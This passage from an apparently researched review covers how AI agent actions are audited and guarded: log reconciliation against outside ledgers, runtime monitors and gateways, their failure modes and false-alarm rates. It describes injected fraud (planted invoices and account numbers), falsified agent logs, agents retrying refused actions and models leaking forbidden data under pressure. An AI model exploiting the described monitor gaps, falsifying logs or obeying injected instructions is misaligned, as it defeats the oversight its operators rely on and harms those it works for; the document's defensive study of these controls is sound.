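Even with Claude's 5 per cent rate of false alarms, most flagged logs would be false alarms where false entries are rare. If 1 in 100 of a company's 10,000 logs contained a false entry, Claude would flag about 49 of those 100 logs and about 515 of the 9,900 others, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. With Gemini, about one in fifty would be correct.

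Twenty volunteers who judged the copies did no better. Each copy received three verdicts, and no one saw both copies of a pair. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might have done better. Separately, five other people read one log for each of the 14 tasks, and their majority answer named the fault in 11. People, too, were thus better at explaining a run than at noticing that its record was false.

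A good explanation can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each reader had to quote passages supporting its answer and mark whether each passage rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87 per cent of its citations as doing so, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage confirmed this for only 69 per cent. Gemini marked 96 per cent and 41 per cent were confirmed, while for DeepSeek the figures were 94 and 48 per cent. Most of the confirmed passages were tool outputs that the harness had put in the log. Only 16 to 22 per cent of citations referred to something the harness had not written, and all of these pointed to one of two files that the benchmark had added, which a company investigating a wrong payment might not have.

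The 28 runs with the modified harness are a harder test because nobody edited their logs afterwards. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each log was a faithful account. Claude said that all 14 logs containing the invented statement were unfaithful. It had reason to suspect them, since the statement reported a test run whose output was missing from the log. When asked only what happened in the run, Claude had earlier quoted the same statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

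Neither model could detect the missing reply. Claude labeled as unfaithful 7 of the 14 logs with an omission, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest logs. This is roughly what Zhao's proof implies, since an omission can leave a log identical to an honest one.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

The study's outside ledger records events at two boundaries. A proxy at the model boundary copies every request from the harness and every reply from the model. The sandbox records every process start and file change at the environment boundary. The ledger's software adds entries but never changes or deletes them. It links the entries in a hash chain and gets a timestamp for the latest one from a public service.

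Two programs then compare the ledger with the log. The query looks for omissions, and the reverse check looks for fabrications and alterations. Each log format needs its own rule for dividing a log into items, where an item is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Each rule takes between 15 and 26 lines of code, and the rest of the mechanism takes about 230.

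On the 28 runs with the modified harness, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented statements. On the 115 falsified copies from the primary runs, the two checks found 98 errors. Fifteen of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent logs, where the researchers had run only the query. But they had written their rules on these primary logs, and the checks could compare each falsified copy with its original, whereas an auditor has only one copy of a log and has never seen it before.

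The next tests come closer to that situation. Dai and colleagues falsified 115 logs from the second set of runs, which they had not used to write any of the rules for dividing a log, and ran the checks on each falsified copy without its original. For the third set, they committed the rules and the list of exemptions to a code repository before the first run.

| Logs | Omissions found | Alterations found | Fabrications found | All |
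|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| Third set, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| Third set, two harnesses added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

These rates are far higher than any reader achieved without raising constant false alarms. They also remain high for omissions, which are hardest to catch by reading the log alone. The number of opencode omissions found, in the last row, should be treated with caution because the researchers corrected it after seeing that their preregistered scoring program could not properly read opencode's exported database. The program had counted only 3 of the 8 omissions as found.

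Dai and colleagues traced the five missed fabrications in the second set to the script that had planted them. It had put some in parts of the log that the reverse check doesn't cover, and others added no new information. With a stricter script, the checks found all 42 fabrications. They rightly kept 38 of 43 as their main result, because they wrote the stricter script after seeing the misses and it plants nothing in the parts of a log that the check can't cover, where a real fault could still occur.

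In a separate adversarial test, a model exposed one weakness in the checks, which the researchers then repaired.

The ledger added little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The data the ledger must store was 1.08 times the size of the logs, but the researchers' software used 2.78 times because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the software stored the rewrites.

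Giving the ledger to the model readers helped less. They named the fault about as often as before, although the share of Claude's citations to material from outside the harness rose from 21.5 to 33.9 per cent. Dai and colleagues didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for false entries, so the study can't show whether a model could replace the two programs. The programs use so few resources that there may be little reason to replace them.

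### Why the first false-alarm rate is not a clean measurement

A check that flagged every log would find every error, so the detection rates mean little without a false-alarm rate. For the second set of runs, the study gives two very different false-alarm rates for the reverse check, 37 of the 115 untouched logs and 1 of the 115.

The difference comes from the exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds to its own log. The researchers named three kinds of exemption before reading any logs from the second set. With only those three, the check flagged 37 logs. After they read the logs and added more exemptions, it flagged 1.

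The final tool output of a run never passes through the proxy, and this harmless gap caused most of the 37 alarms. The researchers had already exempted this output for one harness, and they later extended the exemption to two more. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of the 37 alarms.

Neither number is a good estimate of what an auditor should expect. The 37 include alarms that a company would probably eliminate in its first week, after noticing that nearly every SWE-agent log ended the same way. The 1 comes from the same logs the researchers read to choose the exemptions, so it partly reflects how well they fitted the exemptions to those logs. New logs might contain harmless text that the exemptions don't cover. Exemptions can also hide real errors. In a later test on cline, one suppressed a correct report of a fabrication.

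The third set of runs avoids the problem because nobody could adjust the exemptions after seeing the logs. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 untouched logs and none of the 56 added later. To test whether the rules were too loose to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 untouched logs from the second and third sets with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged all of them.

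Although none of the 140 logs raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, if the logs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same 14 tasks recur, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger. At a rate of 2 per cent, a company that produced 1,000 logs a day would get about 20 false alarms a day, enough to keep one person busy.

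### Omissions that nobody planted

The query correctly flagged some untouched logs in the third set, where SWE-agent had left out real tool calls. Of the 412 calls GPT-5.5 made through this harness, 37 were missing from the saved logs, spread over 19 of the 28 runs. The query flagged 15 of those 19 runs under the thresholds the researchers had registered.

Thirty-five of the 37 missing entries had a harmless cause. In 21 cases the model had requested several tools at once, and in 14 it had added an extra argument. SWE-agent accepts neither, so the harness discarded the calls and told the model why, but it didn't log the calls or the explanations. The other two entries are unexplained.

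Such an omission matters less than a missing payment, because the harness had refused at least 35 of the calls. But an investigator may need to know what an agent tried to do. If the invoice agent asked five times to pay an unregistered account, and the harness rejected each request because of a formatting error, a log without those requests would look normal. Only a record of the traffic between the model and the harness would contain the requests.

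Dai and colleagues also classified every mismatch in 395 untouched logs, including 30 from runs with a smaller model. Most were bookkeeping differences, such as shortened outputs. In 33 logs (about 8 per cent), they found an entry or a gap that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of these logs and aider the other two, so the figure reflects SWE-agent more than harnesses in general. Still, the result suggests that a company would get some use from reconciliation even if it had no reason to suspect anybody.

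### When the ledger is incomplete or wrong

A proxy copies a harness's false statements along with its true ones. To test this, the researchers modified mini-swe-agent to report a failed test as a success to both the model and the log. The model side of the ledger then matched the log.

The sandbox, on the environment side, had recorded the real exit code of each test, which is the number a program returns when it ends, conventionally zero for success. Comparing exit codes revealed the mismatch in all 11 runs where the harness had a failed result to falsify, and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

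The same experiment shows how an outside record can mislead a reader who trusts it too much. In two of the falsified runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude correctly said so for both when it had only the log, but when it also had the ledger, it said the agent had fixed both. Two runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but anyone who uses a ledger should know which parts of it merely repeat what the harness reported.

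The exit code is also the only outside evidence of a run's final tool output, because the proxy has no copy of that output and the sandbox doesn't record its text. The one alteration that the checks missed on the first three harnesses of the third set was to a final tool output. An exit code may be enough for a software test, which either passes or fails. For the last payment of the day, it could show that the payment tool had finished without an error, but a company would need the bank's record to see how much the tool had paid and to whom.

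The comparison also assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. Nothing enforced this in the primary runs. In the third set, the harness and the ledger's recorder had separate database accounts, and the harness could reach the network only through the proxy. No connection got out by any other route. The researchers repeated the 28 modified-harness runs under these restrictions and got the same results.

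Reconciliation doesn't protect against the operator, who runs the sandbox and the ledger and could rewrite the ledger to agree with a false log. Guarding against this requires a copy that the operator doesn't hold, and the model provider had one for the third set. The provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs matched the ledger byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same results with those copies as with the ledger.

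That defence won't always be available. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, though all 426 matched. If the provider keeps no copies, an outside auditor has to trust the company's ledger.

### How far the results carry over

The numbers come from short programming tasks in one operator's sandbox. An agent that works for days produces a much longer log, with more summaries of earlier conversation and more parallel work, and the study did not test the checks on such logs. All three sets of runs used the same tasks, so the third set is a good test of whether the rules work with a new model, but not of whether they work on a new kind of job.

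The researchers also planted only one error at a time, and they designed both the errors and the checks. They committed to the rules in advance, which limits how much designing both could have helped them. Real faults may occur several at once or in forms nobody thought to plant. It is reassuring that the query found SWE-agent's missing calls when nobody was looking for them.

The biggest difference for the invoice agent is that its payments take effect at the bank, whereas a coding agent mostly changes files on the machine that the sandbox monitors. Reconciliation still applies if the bank's record replaces the sandbox's, but it then has to deal with matching windows and the other complications of bank statements.

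### A true record of a harmful action

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a convincing invoice for chairs that nobody delivered, and the agent pays 4,200 euros. The harness logs the payment correctly, and the proxy and bank records show the same amount and account. Reconciliation finds no error because the records contain none. A complete and accurate log establishes what the agent did, but judging whether the agent should have done it requires a rule and usually some further facts.

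The same is true of the e-mail in Zhao's example that was confirmed only in the agent's own chat window. The agent's log and the mail gateway's record show the same recipient and attachment, so the e-mail would pass any reconciliation of the two, even though it broke the firm's policy. Zhao cites a draft internet standard for agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

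The same draft's minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore contain every e-mail and meet that minimum without showing whether each one went to the approved recipient.

Janssen (2026) argues more generally, in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, that answering a yes-or-no question about specific events requires a record that places the events in the categories the rule uses and includes the relation between events on which the answer depends. A plain log, which lists each action, its time and whether the system permitted it, often lacks both.

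| Question | What a plain log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | That the agent sent something | Whether the data was protected, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | When the action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Was the agent's authority valid when it acted? | That the system permitted the action | Whether somebody had granted the authority, limited it or withdrawn it by then |
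| Did an information barrier hold? | That one agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |

The information barrier is the hardest of these. Suppose a bank has one agent that reads confidential documents about a takeover and another that writes to the trading desk. A perfect log would show two permitted actions even if the message contained information from the documents, which would be a breach. A record of where each piece of text came from could help, but Janssen acknowledges that it would be incomplete if a summary dropped its sources or a person carried the information from one screen to another.

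Janssen supports the argument with constructed cases and has not yet published any measurements. In the planned experiment, three panels of experts would judge the same cases from different records: a plain log, a log with the relations added, and a log with both the relations and the legal categories. If the experts with the plain log did as well as those with the fullest record, the argument would be wrong or trivial, at least for those cases.

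Even the fullest record leaves some questions open. Zhao notes that an approval in the server shows that somebody approved a particular e-mail, but not what that person understood at the time. Checking a rule such as "disclose no identifying information" also requires somebody to read the attachment and judge it. Janssen accepts that a record could have every category and relation in place and still be incomplete or false, so a company would have to reconcile that record too.

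## How enforcement works and what it cannot decide

An enforcement point, or guard, has less evidence than a reconciler because it decides before there is a bank entry and before anyone knows what the agent will do next.

### One refused payment

Suppose an invoice for 4,200 euros arrives in the chair supplier's name, with an account number that the company has never used. The agent matches it to the purchase order and requests the payment. The company has put a gateway between the harness and the bank, and only the gateway holds the bank credentials. It handles the request in five steps:

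1. It intercepts the tool call and holds it while the agent waits.
2. It gathers context by looking up the supplier's account in the supplier register, the purchase order and any approval from a clerk.
3. It applies the company's policy, which has three rules. The account must be in the register, the amount must match the purchase order, and a clerk must have approved any payment above 4,000 euros.
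4. It decides. The account isn't in the register, so the gateway refuses the payment and tells the agent why.
5. It logs the request, the facts it looked up, the rule that failed and the decision.

At step 4, the gateway would have allowed the payment if all three rules had held. If only the approval had been missing, it could have held the payment and asked a clerk. It could also have modified the payment, such as by moving its date to the next morning so that somebody could look at it first. The agent log and the bank's record would then show different dates, so the gateway should log both versions. Otherwise a reconciler would report an alteration.

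Most of the difficulty is in step 2, because a correct policy can still give the wrong decision if its facts are wrong. The gateway should query the register itself rather than rely on the agent's conversation, which includes text that strangers wrote. Step 5 matters because the gateway's log may be the only evidence outside the harness that the agent requested the refused payment.

### The reference monitor

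Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since 1972, when a study James Anderson led for the US Air Force described the reference monitor. The standard has four requirements.

| Requirement | What it means for the payment gateway | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be bypassed | No payment reaches the bank by another route | Another program on the same machine also holds bank credentials |
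| Can be evaluated | Somebody can analyse and test the whole mechanism | The policy has grown to 600 rules that nobody understands |
| Always invoked | The gateway checks every payment | It checks the first payment in a batch and lets the others follow |
| Tamper-proof | The agent cannot change the gateway, its rules or the register | The rules are in a folder where the agent can write |

Whether an agent can bypass the gateway depends mainly on where the gateway is placed, as the guardscope tests showed. The requirement that somebody can evaluate the mechanism is hardest to meet when the guard uses a language model, because a company can test a model on thousands of payments but can't analyse it completely.

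*Tether* takes the opposite approach. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language that can also check mathematical proofs, so whoever writes a policy can prove, for example, that it never permits network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof doesn't cover how Tether infers what each command did. If that inference is wrong, Tether will apply the policy to the wrong action.

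All four requirements concern the mechanism, not the rule it applies. A reference monitor that meets all four would still allow the payment to the fraudster if its only rule were to allow payment of any invoice below 5,000 euros.

### Failing open and failing closed

If the gateway can't reach the supplier register, it must either block the action (fail closed) or allow it unchecked (fail open). The company can choose separately for each type of action. It could allow the agent to read invoices, since doing so without a check does little harm, but block payments because it may never get the money back.

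A guard that relies on a language model can also fail when the model declines to answer. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to examine agents' pending actions. The provider's safety filters sometimes rejected these requests, mostly when the agent's record contained malicious activity. The researchers counted each rejection as a flag, so the guard failed closed. Failing open would have let through many of the actions that most needed checking.

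Some guards fail open by accident. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a language model writes limits on the arguments of each tool call. An early version of the software silently discarded about a quarter of these limits because it could not parse them, so they blocked nothing. The later version has an explicit setting for what happens when a limit fails to run. None of the 340 limits in the tests failed, so the setting did not affect the results.

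A guard can also respond promptly while relying on outdated facts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a guard that read permissions from a stored copy and refreshed it only occasionally. The guard allowed every action whose permission had just been withdrawn. Such a guard appears to be working, so the company should set a maximum age for stored permissions and treat anything older as missing.

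### Rules that a guard can enforce by stopping the agent

Even a guard that never fails can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider proved the basic result in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) summarises and extends it. Schneider considered a monitor that observes a program with no information about what it will do later. Each time the program attempts an action, the monitor must either accept it at once or end the run. Such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties.

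A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, there is a definite point at which the violation occurs, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, a rule *P* is a safety property if, for every run *σ*:

¬*P*(*σ*) ⇒ ∃*σ*′ ≤ *σ*: ∀*τ* ≥ *σ*′: ¬*P*(*τ*)

Here ¬ means "not", ∃ means "there is", *σ*′ ≤ *σ* means that *σ*′ is an initial part of *σ*, and *τ* ≥ *σ*′ means that *τ* is a run that begins with *σ*′. So every run that breaks the rule has an initial part after which no continuation can obey the rule.

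"No payment before approval" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with a small automaton, a machine that remembers only which of a few states it is in. The company would need one for each invoice:

| Current state | If the clerk approves | If the agent requests payment |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved (the starting state) | Move to "approved" | End the run |
| Approved | Stay | Allow the payment and stay |

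The agent's request looks the same in both states, so a check based only on the request can't enforce this rule. A third state, "paid", would also let the monitor stop a second payment of the same invoice.

"Every invoice is eventually paid" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property, which requires something good to happen. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Ending the run would only ensure that the agent never pays it.

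Adding a deadline gives a rule a definite moment of violation, but it doesn't let a guard enforce the rule. "Every invoice is paid within 30 days" is broken when the thirtieth day ends with an invoice unpaid. The passage of time causes that violation, so there is no action for a guard to refuse.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Unlike Schneider's monitor, which ends the run, most products refuse a single payment and let the agent continue. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, traces this ability to a model called the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without ending the run and can also insert an action that the program never requested.

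Suppose the company requires an entry in its accounts for every payment. When the agent requests a payment, Schneider's monitor has to decide whether to allow it before the monitor can tell whether the agent will write the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment, let the agent continue, and release it once the agent has written the entry. It could also write a missing entry itself.

Khoury and Hallé report that a monitor able to hold back any action for any length of time can enforce the "infinite renewal" properties, which include every safety property and some liveness properties. Under such a property, a valid run that never ends repeatedly reaches points where everything so far satisfies the property, and at those points the monitor releases the actions it has held.

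This is an upper limit, because an agent often needs the result of one action before it can take the next. If the entry in the accounts must include the bank's reference number, the agent can't write the entry until the bank has paid, and the gateway can't make up a number. Ligatti and colleagues, who introduced edit automata, make the same point about e-mail. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's reply, and then decide not to send the message.

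Holding back a command's effects works better on the agent's own computer. *Tether* runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

Tether also labels sensitive files and passes the label on when data moves. Suppose the agent uploads a harmless report, copies the company's confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second.

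Researchers judge a guard that can edit a run by two standards. A guard is sound if no run that gets past it breaks the rule, and transparent if a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gateway that refuses every payment is sound.

A guard can block a harmless action either because it isn't transparent, meaning that it stops some actions its rule allows, or because it correctly applies a rule that forbids the action. Tether has the first problem by design. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them, because system calls don't show whether it did.

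With one policy for all tasks, Tether wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one collection of coding tasks and 5.0 per cent on another. It stopped every attack in scope, but the scope included only attacks that rules about data flow can describe. It excluded attacks that relied on untraced interactions, such as database queries, although Tether can block these altogether. It also excluded attacks whose harm lay in their meaning and which broke no such rule.

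### Events that a guard can only observe

Khoury and Hallé sort actions into four kinds by what a monitor can do about them. The examples here are for the payment gateway.

| Kind of action | Can the guard add it? | Can the guard prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | An entry in the company's accounts |
| Insertable | Yes | No | A delay before a payment |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | A clerk's approval, which the gateway can disregard but not invent |
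| Observable | No | No | A fee that the bank deducts |

A monitor can report any violation if it has a record of the action that caused it, but a guard can prevent a violation only if it can suppress the action that completes it. A monitor can therefore detect violations caused by events that no guard controls, such as the bank deducting a fee it never agreed with the company, a clerk manually paying an invoice that the agent has already paid, or the thirtieth day ending.

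*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a tool that enforces rules in the Linux kernel and distinguishes between operations it can block and those it can only observe. Some points in the kernel run a check before an operation completes and can block it, while others report it only afterwards. Policy writers choose whether a violation triggers an alert, blocks the operation or ends the process. BPFence rejects any policy that would block an operation the kernel can only observe, and it permits only an alert for a missed deadline.

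A policy that combines a deadline with a prohibition can only raise alerts, so an author who wants refusals should put them in separate policies. The checkpoints a kernel offers also determine whether an event can be refused or only observed, so this may differ between machines.

In one of Galletta's examples, BPFence ends a process that reads a private login key, connects to another computer and then tries to start a program. Each step is ordinary on its own, so the kernel has to keep track of the earlier ones. Galletta proves that the generated monitors are sound, meaning they raise no false alarms, and complete, meaning they miss no violations of the policy. Soundness in this sense is closer to transparency as defined above.

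The proof holds only if the policy's events are attached to the right checkpoints, BPFence is loaded before the process starts, and the kernel, compiler and loader are trustworthy. It also assumes that nobody deliberately tries to evade the policy. Galletta evaluated BPFence on seven case studies based on real attacks and reports an overhead low enough for production use.

BPFence can stop harmless work and still have "no false alarms" in the sense its proof uses. An administrator's maintenance script might read a login key, connect to another computer and start a program for good reasons. BPFence would end the script, and under the proof's definition this would be a correct decision, because the script broke the policy as written.

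A guard may also lack the facts to decide correctly. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves that a guard can decide every case correctly only if it can distinguish any two situations that call for opposite decisions. Suppose the chair supplier's account is in the register and the invoice matches the purchase order, but the chairs never arrived. If the gateway checks only the register and the order, it can't distinguish this case from an honest one. A gateway that must never pay for undelivered goods would then have to refuse both. No rule applied to the same two documents could separate the cases, but access to the warehouse's delivery records would solve the problem.

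### Rules over one call and rules over the history

AgentSpec is a well-known system for enforcing rules on agents. Users write the rules in a small, purpose-built language, and AgentSpec checks them when the agent proposes a tool call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rules for this family of systems: refuse a payment above a certain amount, allow only listed tools, ask the user before any deletion. Such a rule depends on the pending call and perhaps on a record of something earlier in the session.

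They argue that this is often not enough. In one of their examples, two runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the payment goes to an account the company has paid before. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an e-mail. Without the history, an enforcer can't tell from the final call which run is honest.

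Kekatos and colleagues therefore tested rules that take earlier events into account. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. An existing program, MonPoly, can check such rules. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs.

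Zheng and colleagues cite the 29.3 per cent figure as evidence of how often formal monitors produce false positives. The figure has a narrower meaning in the original paper, where it refers to 36 of 123 harmless runs (95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8 per cent). The runs were recordings, so nothing was blocked.

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no run could satisfy a rule that requires an approval. The monitor therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues say that a list of keywords would have done the same. On the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, the five rules flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

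In 52.5 per cent of the runs in another collection, τ-bench, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything. The rules might do much better there, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to test detection. Kekatos and colleagues don't consider 29.3 per cent acceptable for blocking and suggest using the general rules to select runs for human review.

A more specific rule flags a payment only if the receiving account has not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 of 25 for the general payment rule, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. For the invoice agent, the rule would stop the payment to the fraudster's new account, but it would also stop the first payment to every new supplier.

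### A plan for each task, with a second look

Rules can differ from task to task. In Shavit's design, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools and writes a plan before the agent reads any outside text. The plan lists the tools the task needs, limits on their arguments and sometimes the order of calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan, in a median of 5.7 microseconds. If the request is to summarise a calendar event, the plan contains no e-mail tool, so the code blocks any attempt to send an e-mail.

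On recorded AgentDojo runs, the full check reduced the attack success rate from 45.7 to 3.3 per cent, but it flagged at least one call in 40 per cent of harmless tasks. A plan can easily omit a tool that the agent later needs, and the ordering rules caused the most trouble.

Shavit reduces false flags in two ways. Calls that only read the user's own data skip the check, on the reasoning that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. A reasoning model then reviews the calls that are still flagged. It receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but not the tools' outputs, so instructions hidden in a document can't reach it that way. If the model gives no usable answer, the call stays flagged.

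The second check cleared 22 to 25 per cent of the harmless calls it reviewed and none of the 226 to 242 harmful ones. It took about 3.6 seconds per call, which is slow for software but faster than a human reviewer.

One of Shavit's headline results pairs two rates that use different criteria. Without the ordering rules, and with reads exempt, the check "blocks 8.8% of benign tasks at 4.3% attack success". An attack counted as stopped if the check either blocked or merely flagged the harmful call, but the 8.8 per cent includes only outright blocks. The comparable rate for harmless tasks is the share with any flag, which was 27.6 per cent, or 21.1 per cent after the second look.

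A much simpler defence, in which a model chooses the permitted tools in advance, let 6.5 per cent of attacks succeed with no loss of useful work. Shavit, who works for a security company, reports this comparison and calls the simpler defence a strong baseline. All the security figures come from recordings of an older model. In a live trial with a current agent, no attacks succeeded even without the defence, so the trial couldn't show whether the defence helps.

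### Cheap rules that call in a model

Zhang and colleagues reverse the order. Rules that take little compute first select the pending actions that deserve attention, and a model auditor then examines those actions before they run. A rule can cover a single action, such as a shell command that matches a pattern, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out.

The auditor reads the agent's recent history and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The system blocks the pending action and terminates the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. An agent can therefore complete two suspicious actions before the guard steps in, so for suspicious verdicts the system works more like a monitor that can shut the agent down.

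Another language model tunes the rules and the auditor's instructions by examining past mistakes. The system keeps a revision only if it raises this score:

*J* = TPR − FPR − *λC*/*C*₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, *C* is the number of tokens the audits use (tokens are the units of text for which model providers charge), and *C*₀ is the number they used before tuning. With *λ* set to 0.1, halving token use counts as much as a gain of five percentage points in detection.

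Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 149 recorded runs (81 harmful and 68 harmless) from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

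The tuned rules cut the cost by more than two thirds but missed some attacks that a full audit caught. In five of the ten runs where this happened, the rules never selected the decisive action. Two of these actions were mouse clicks. The benchmark records a click by the button's number, not its text, so no rule could have identified what the agent was clicking.

The false-block rate of 5.9 per cent, or 4 of 68 harmless runs, is probably too optimistic. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs, or 24.2 per cent. Both samples are small, and the combined rate is about 12 per cent. A company should measure the rate on its own agent's work before it lets such a system terminate anything.

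### The gap between the check and the payment

All these systems approve an action before it happens, and the facts can change in between. Alglave and Cousot give the example of an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The message "ready" is still in the agent's context, but it describes the draft before her edit.

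The cached permissions that Zheng and colleagues tested were part of a larger study of this gap. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access, and had another program change the database while the agent's action was pending. Some changes made the action unsafe. Others were harmless, such as a new note in an audit field. They compared several guards on a real database:

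- A preflight check reads the facts, approves the action and then writes the change as a separate step.
- A global guard refuses if anything in the database has changed since the agent looked.
- A version guard refuses if the record in question has changed.
- A condition guard checks the facts that make the action safe as part of the same database command that carries it out.

When the researchers forced every change into the gap, the preflight check allowed all the unsafe actions, while the global, version and condition guards allowed none. Among 1,600 harmless changes, where any refusal was a false block, the global guard refused every action, the version guard refused 80 per cent, and the condition guard refused none.

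The 80 per cent reflects the test's design, because the researchers changed the record itself in four fifths of the harmless cases and the version guard always refuses when the record has changed. The rate in practice depends on how often people edit records for unrelated reasons. When other programs made changes at random times under heavy load, the version guard's false blocks rose from 4.8 to 45.5 per cent of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 per cent.

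The preflight check did much better under random timing than in the forced tests, letting through at most 0.2 per cent unsafe actions, because the gap between reading the facts and writing lasted less than a millisecond. With no check, up to 66 per cent of attempts were unsafe, because the agent had read the facts 0.3 seconds before writing. A short gap may be tolerable for a routine action, but the forced tests show that a preflight check does not guarantee safety.

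Version numbers create their own risk if the model supplies them. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had been given, and occasionally it happened to match the record's new version. Across three models, this allowed unsafe actions in 4.9 per cent of decisions. There were no such actions when the software stored the number itself.

The condition guard can stop only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside the list, such as an expired approval, and the guard allowed all five. The version guard stopped three of them, because those hazards had changed the record. For the invoice agent, a version guard might refuse a payment because somebody had corrected the supplier's phone number, while a condition guard would allow one despite a new fraud warning that its conditions didn't cover.

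The condition guard also requires the check and the action to happen in the same database. A payment happens at the bank, so the clerk could withdraw approval just after the gateway has confirmed it and sent the instruction. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a separate service grants permission before the database acts. It allowed 9.1 per cent unsafe actions in the forced tests and at most 0.5 per cent with random timing. They recommend that the system carrying out the action verify the permission itself. A bank does this if it waits for the clerk's own confirmation before moving the money.

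An agent may try again after a correct refusal. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models different explanations for a refusal in cases where no retry would have been safe. The models tried again in 48.2 per cent of cases when they were told only that the record had changed and were shown a copy that might be out of date. This fell to 5.2 per cent when they were given the current facts and told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when the message also named the condition. So the gateway should tell the invoice agent that the account isn't in the supplier register, and be ready to refuse the same payment again.

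## What late detection costs and what wrong blocking costs

A company that relies on a monitor loses money from the time of a bad payment until somebody responds to the alert, while one that relies on a guard loses money each time the guard refuses a good payment. Few studies have tested the same agents under both arrangements, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) did so with six models from six companies.

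### The same agents unmonitored, observed and blocked

Each model worked as an assistant in six fields, including finance, law and drug safety, with a few simulated tools that returned invented personal data. In each field, seven requests asked for data that the rules forbade, most of them with some pressure or pretence added, and two asked only for permitted data. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request in three modes:

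- In unmonitored mode, the software applied no rules.
- In observe mode, the software recorded every forbidden call but let it go ahead, and the model received the same text as in unmonitored mode.
- In enforce mode, the software refused forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output.

With several versions of the instructions and three repeats of each combination, this produced 17,420 usable conversations.

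Enforcement reduced leaks in all six models. A conversation counted as a leak if the model attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its answer. With neutral instructions, the share of conversations with a leak fell by between 6 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31 (GLM-4.7). The reductions were smaller when the instructions stressed safety, because the models already leaked less. Some leaks remained under enforcement. GLM-4.7 leaked in 57 per cent of conversations across the three modes combined. If observe mode did not change its leak rate, it still leaked in about 36 per cent of conversations under enforcement.

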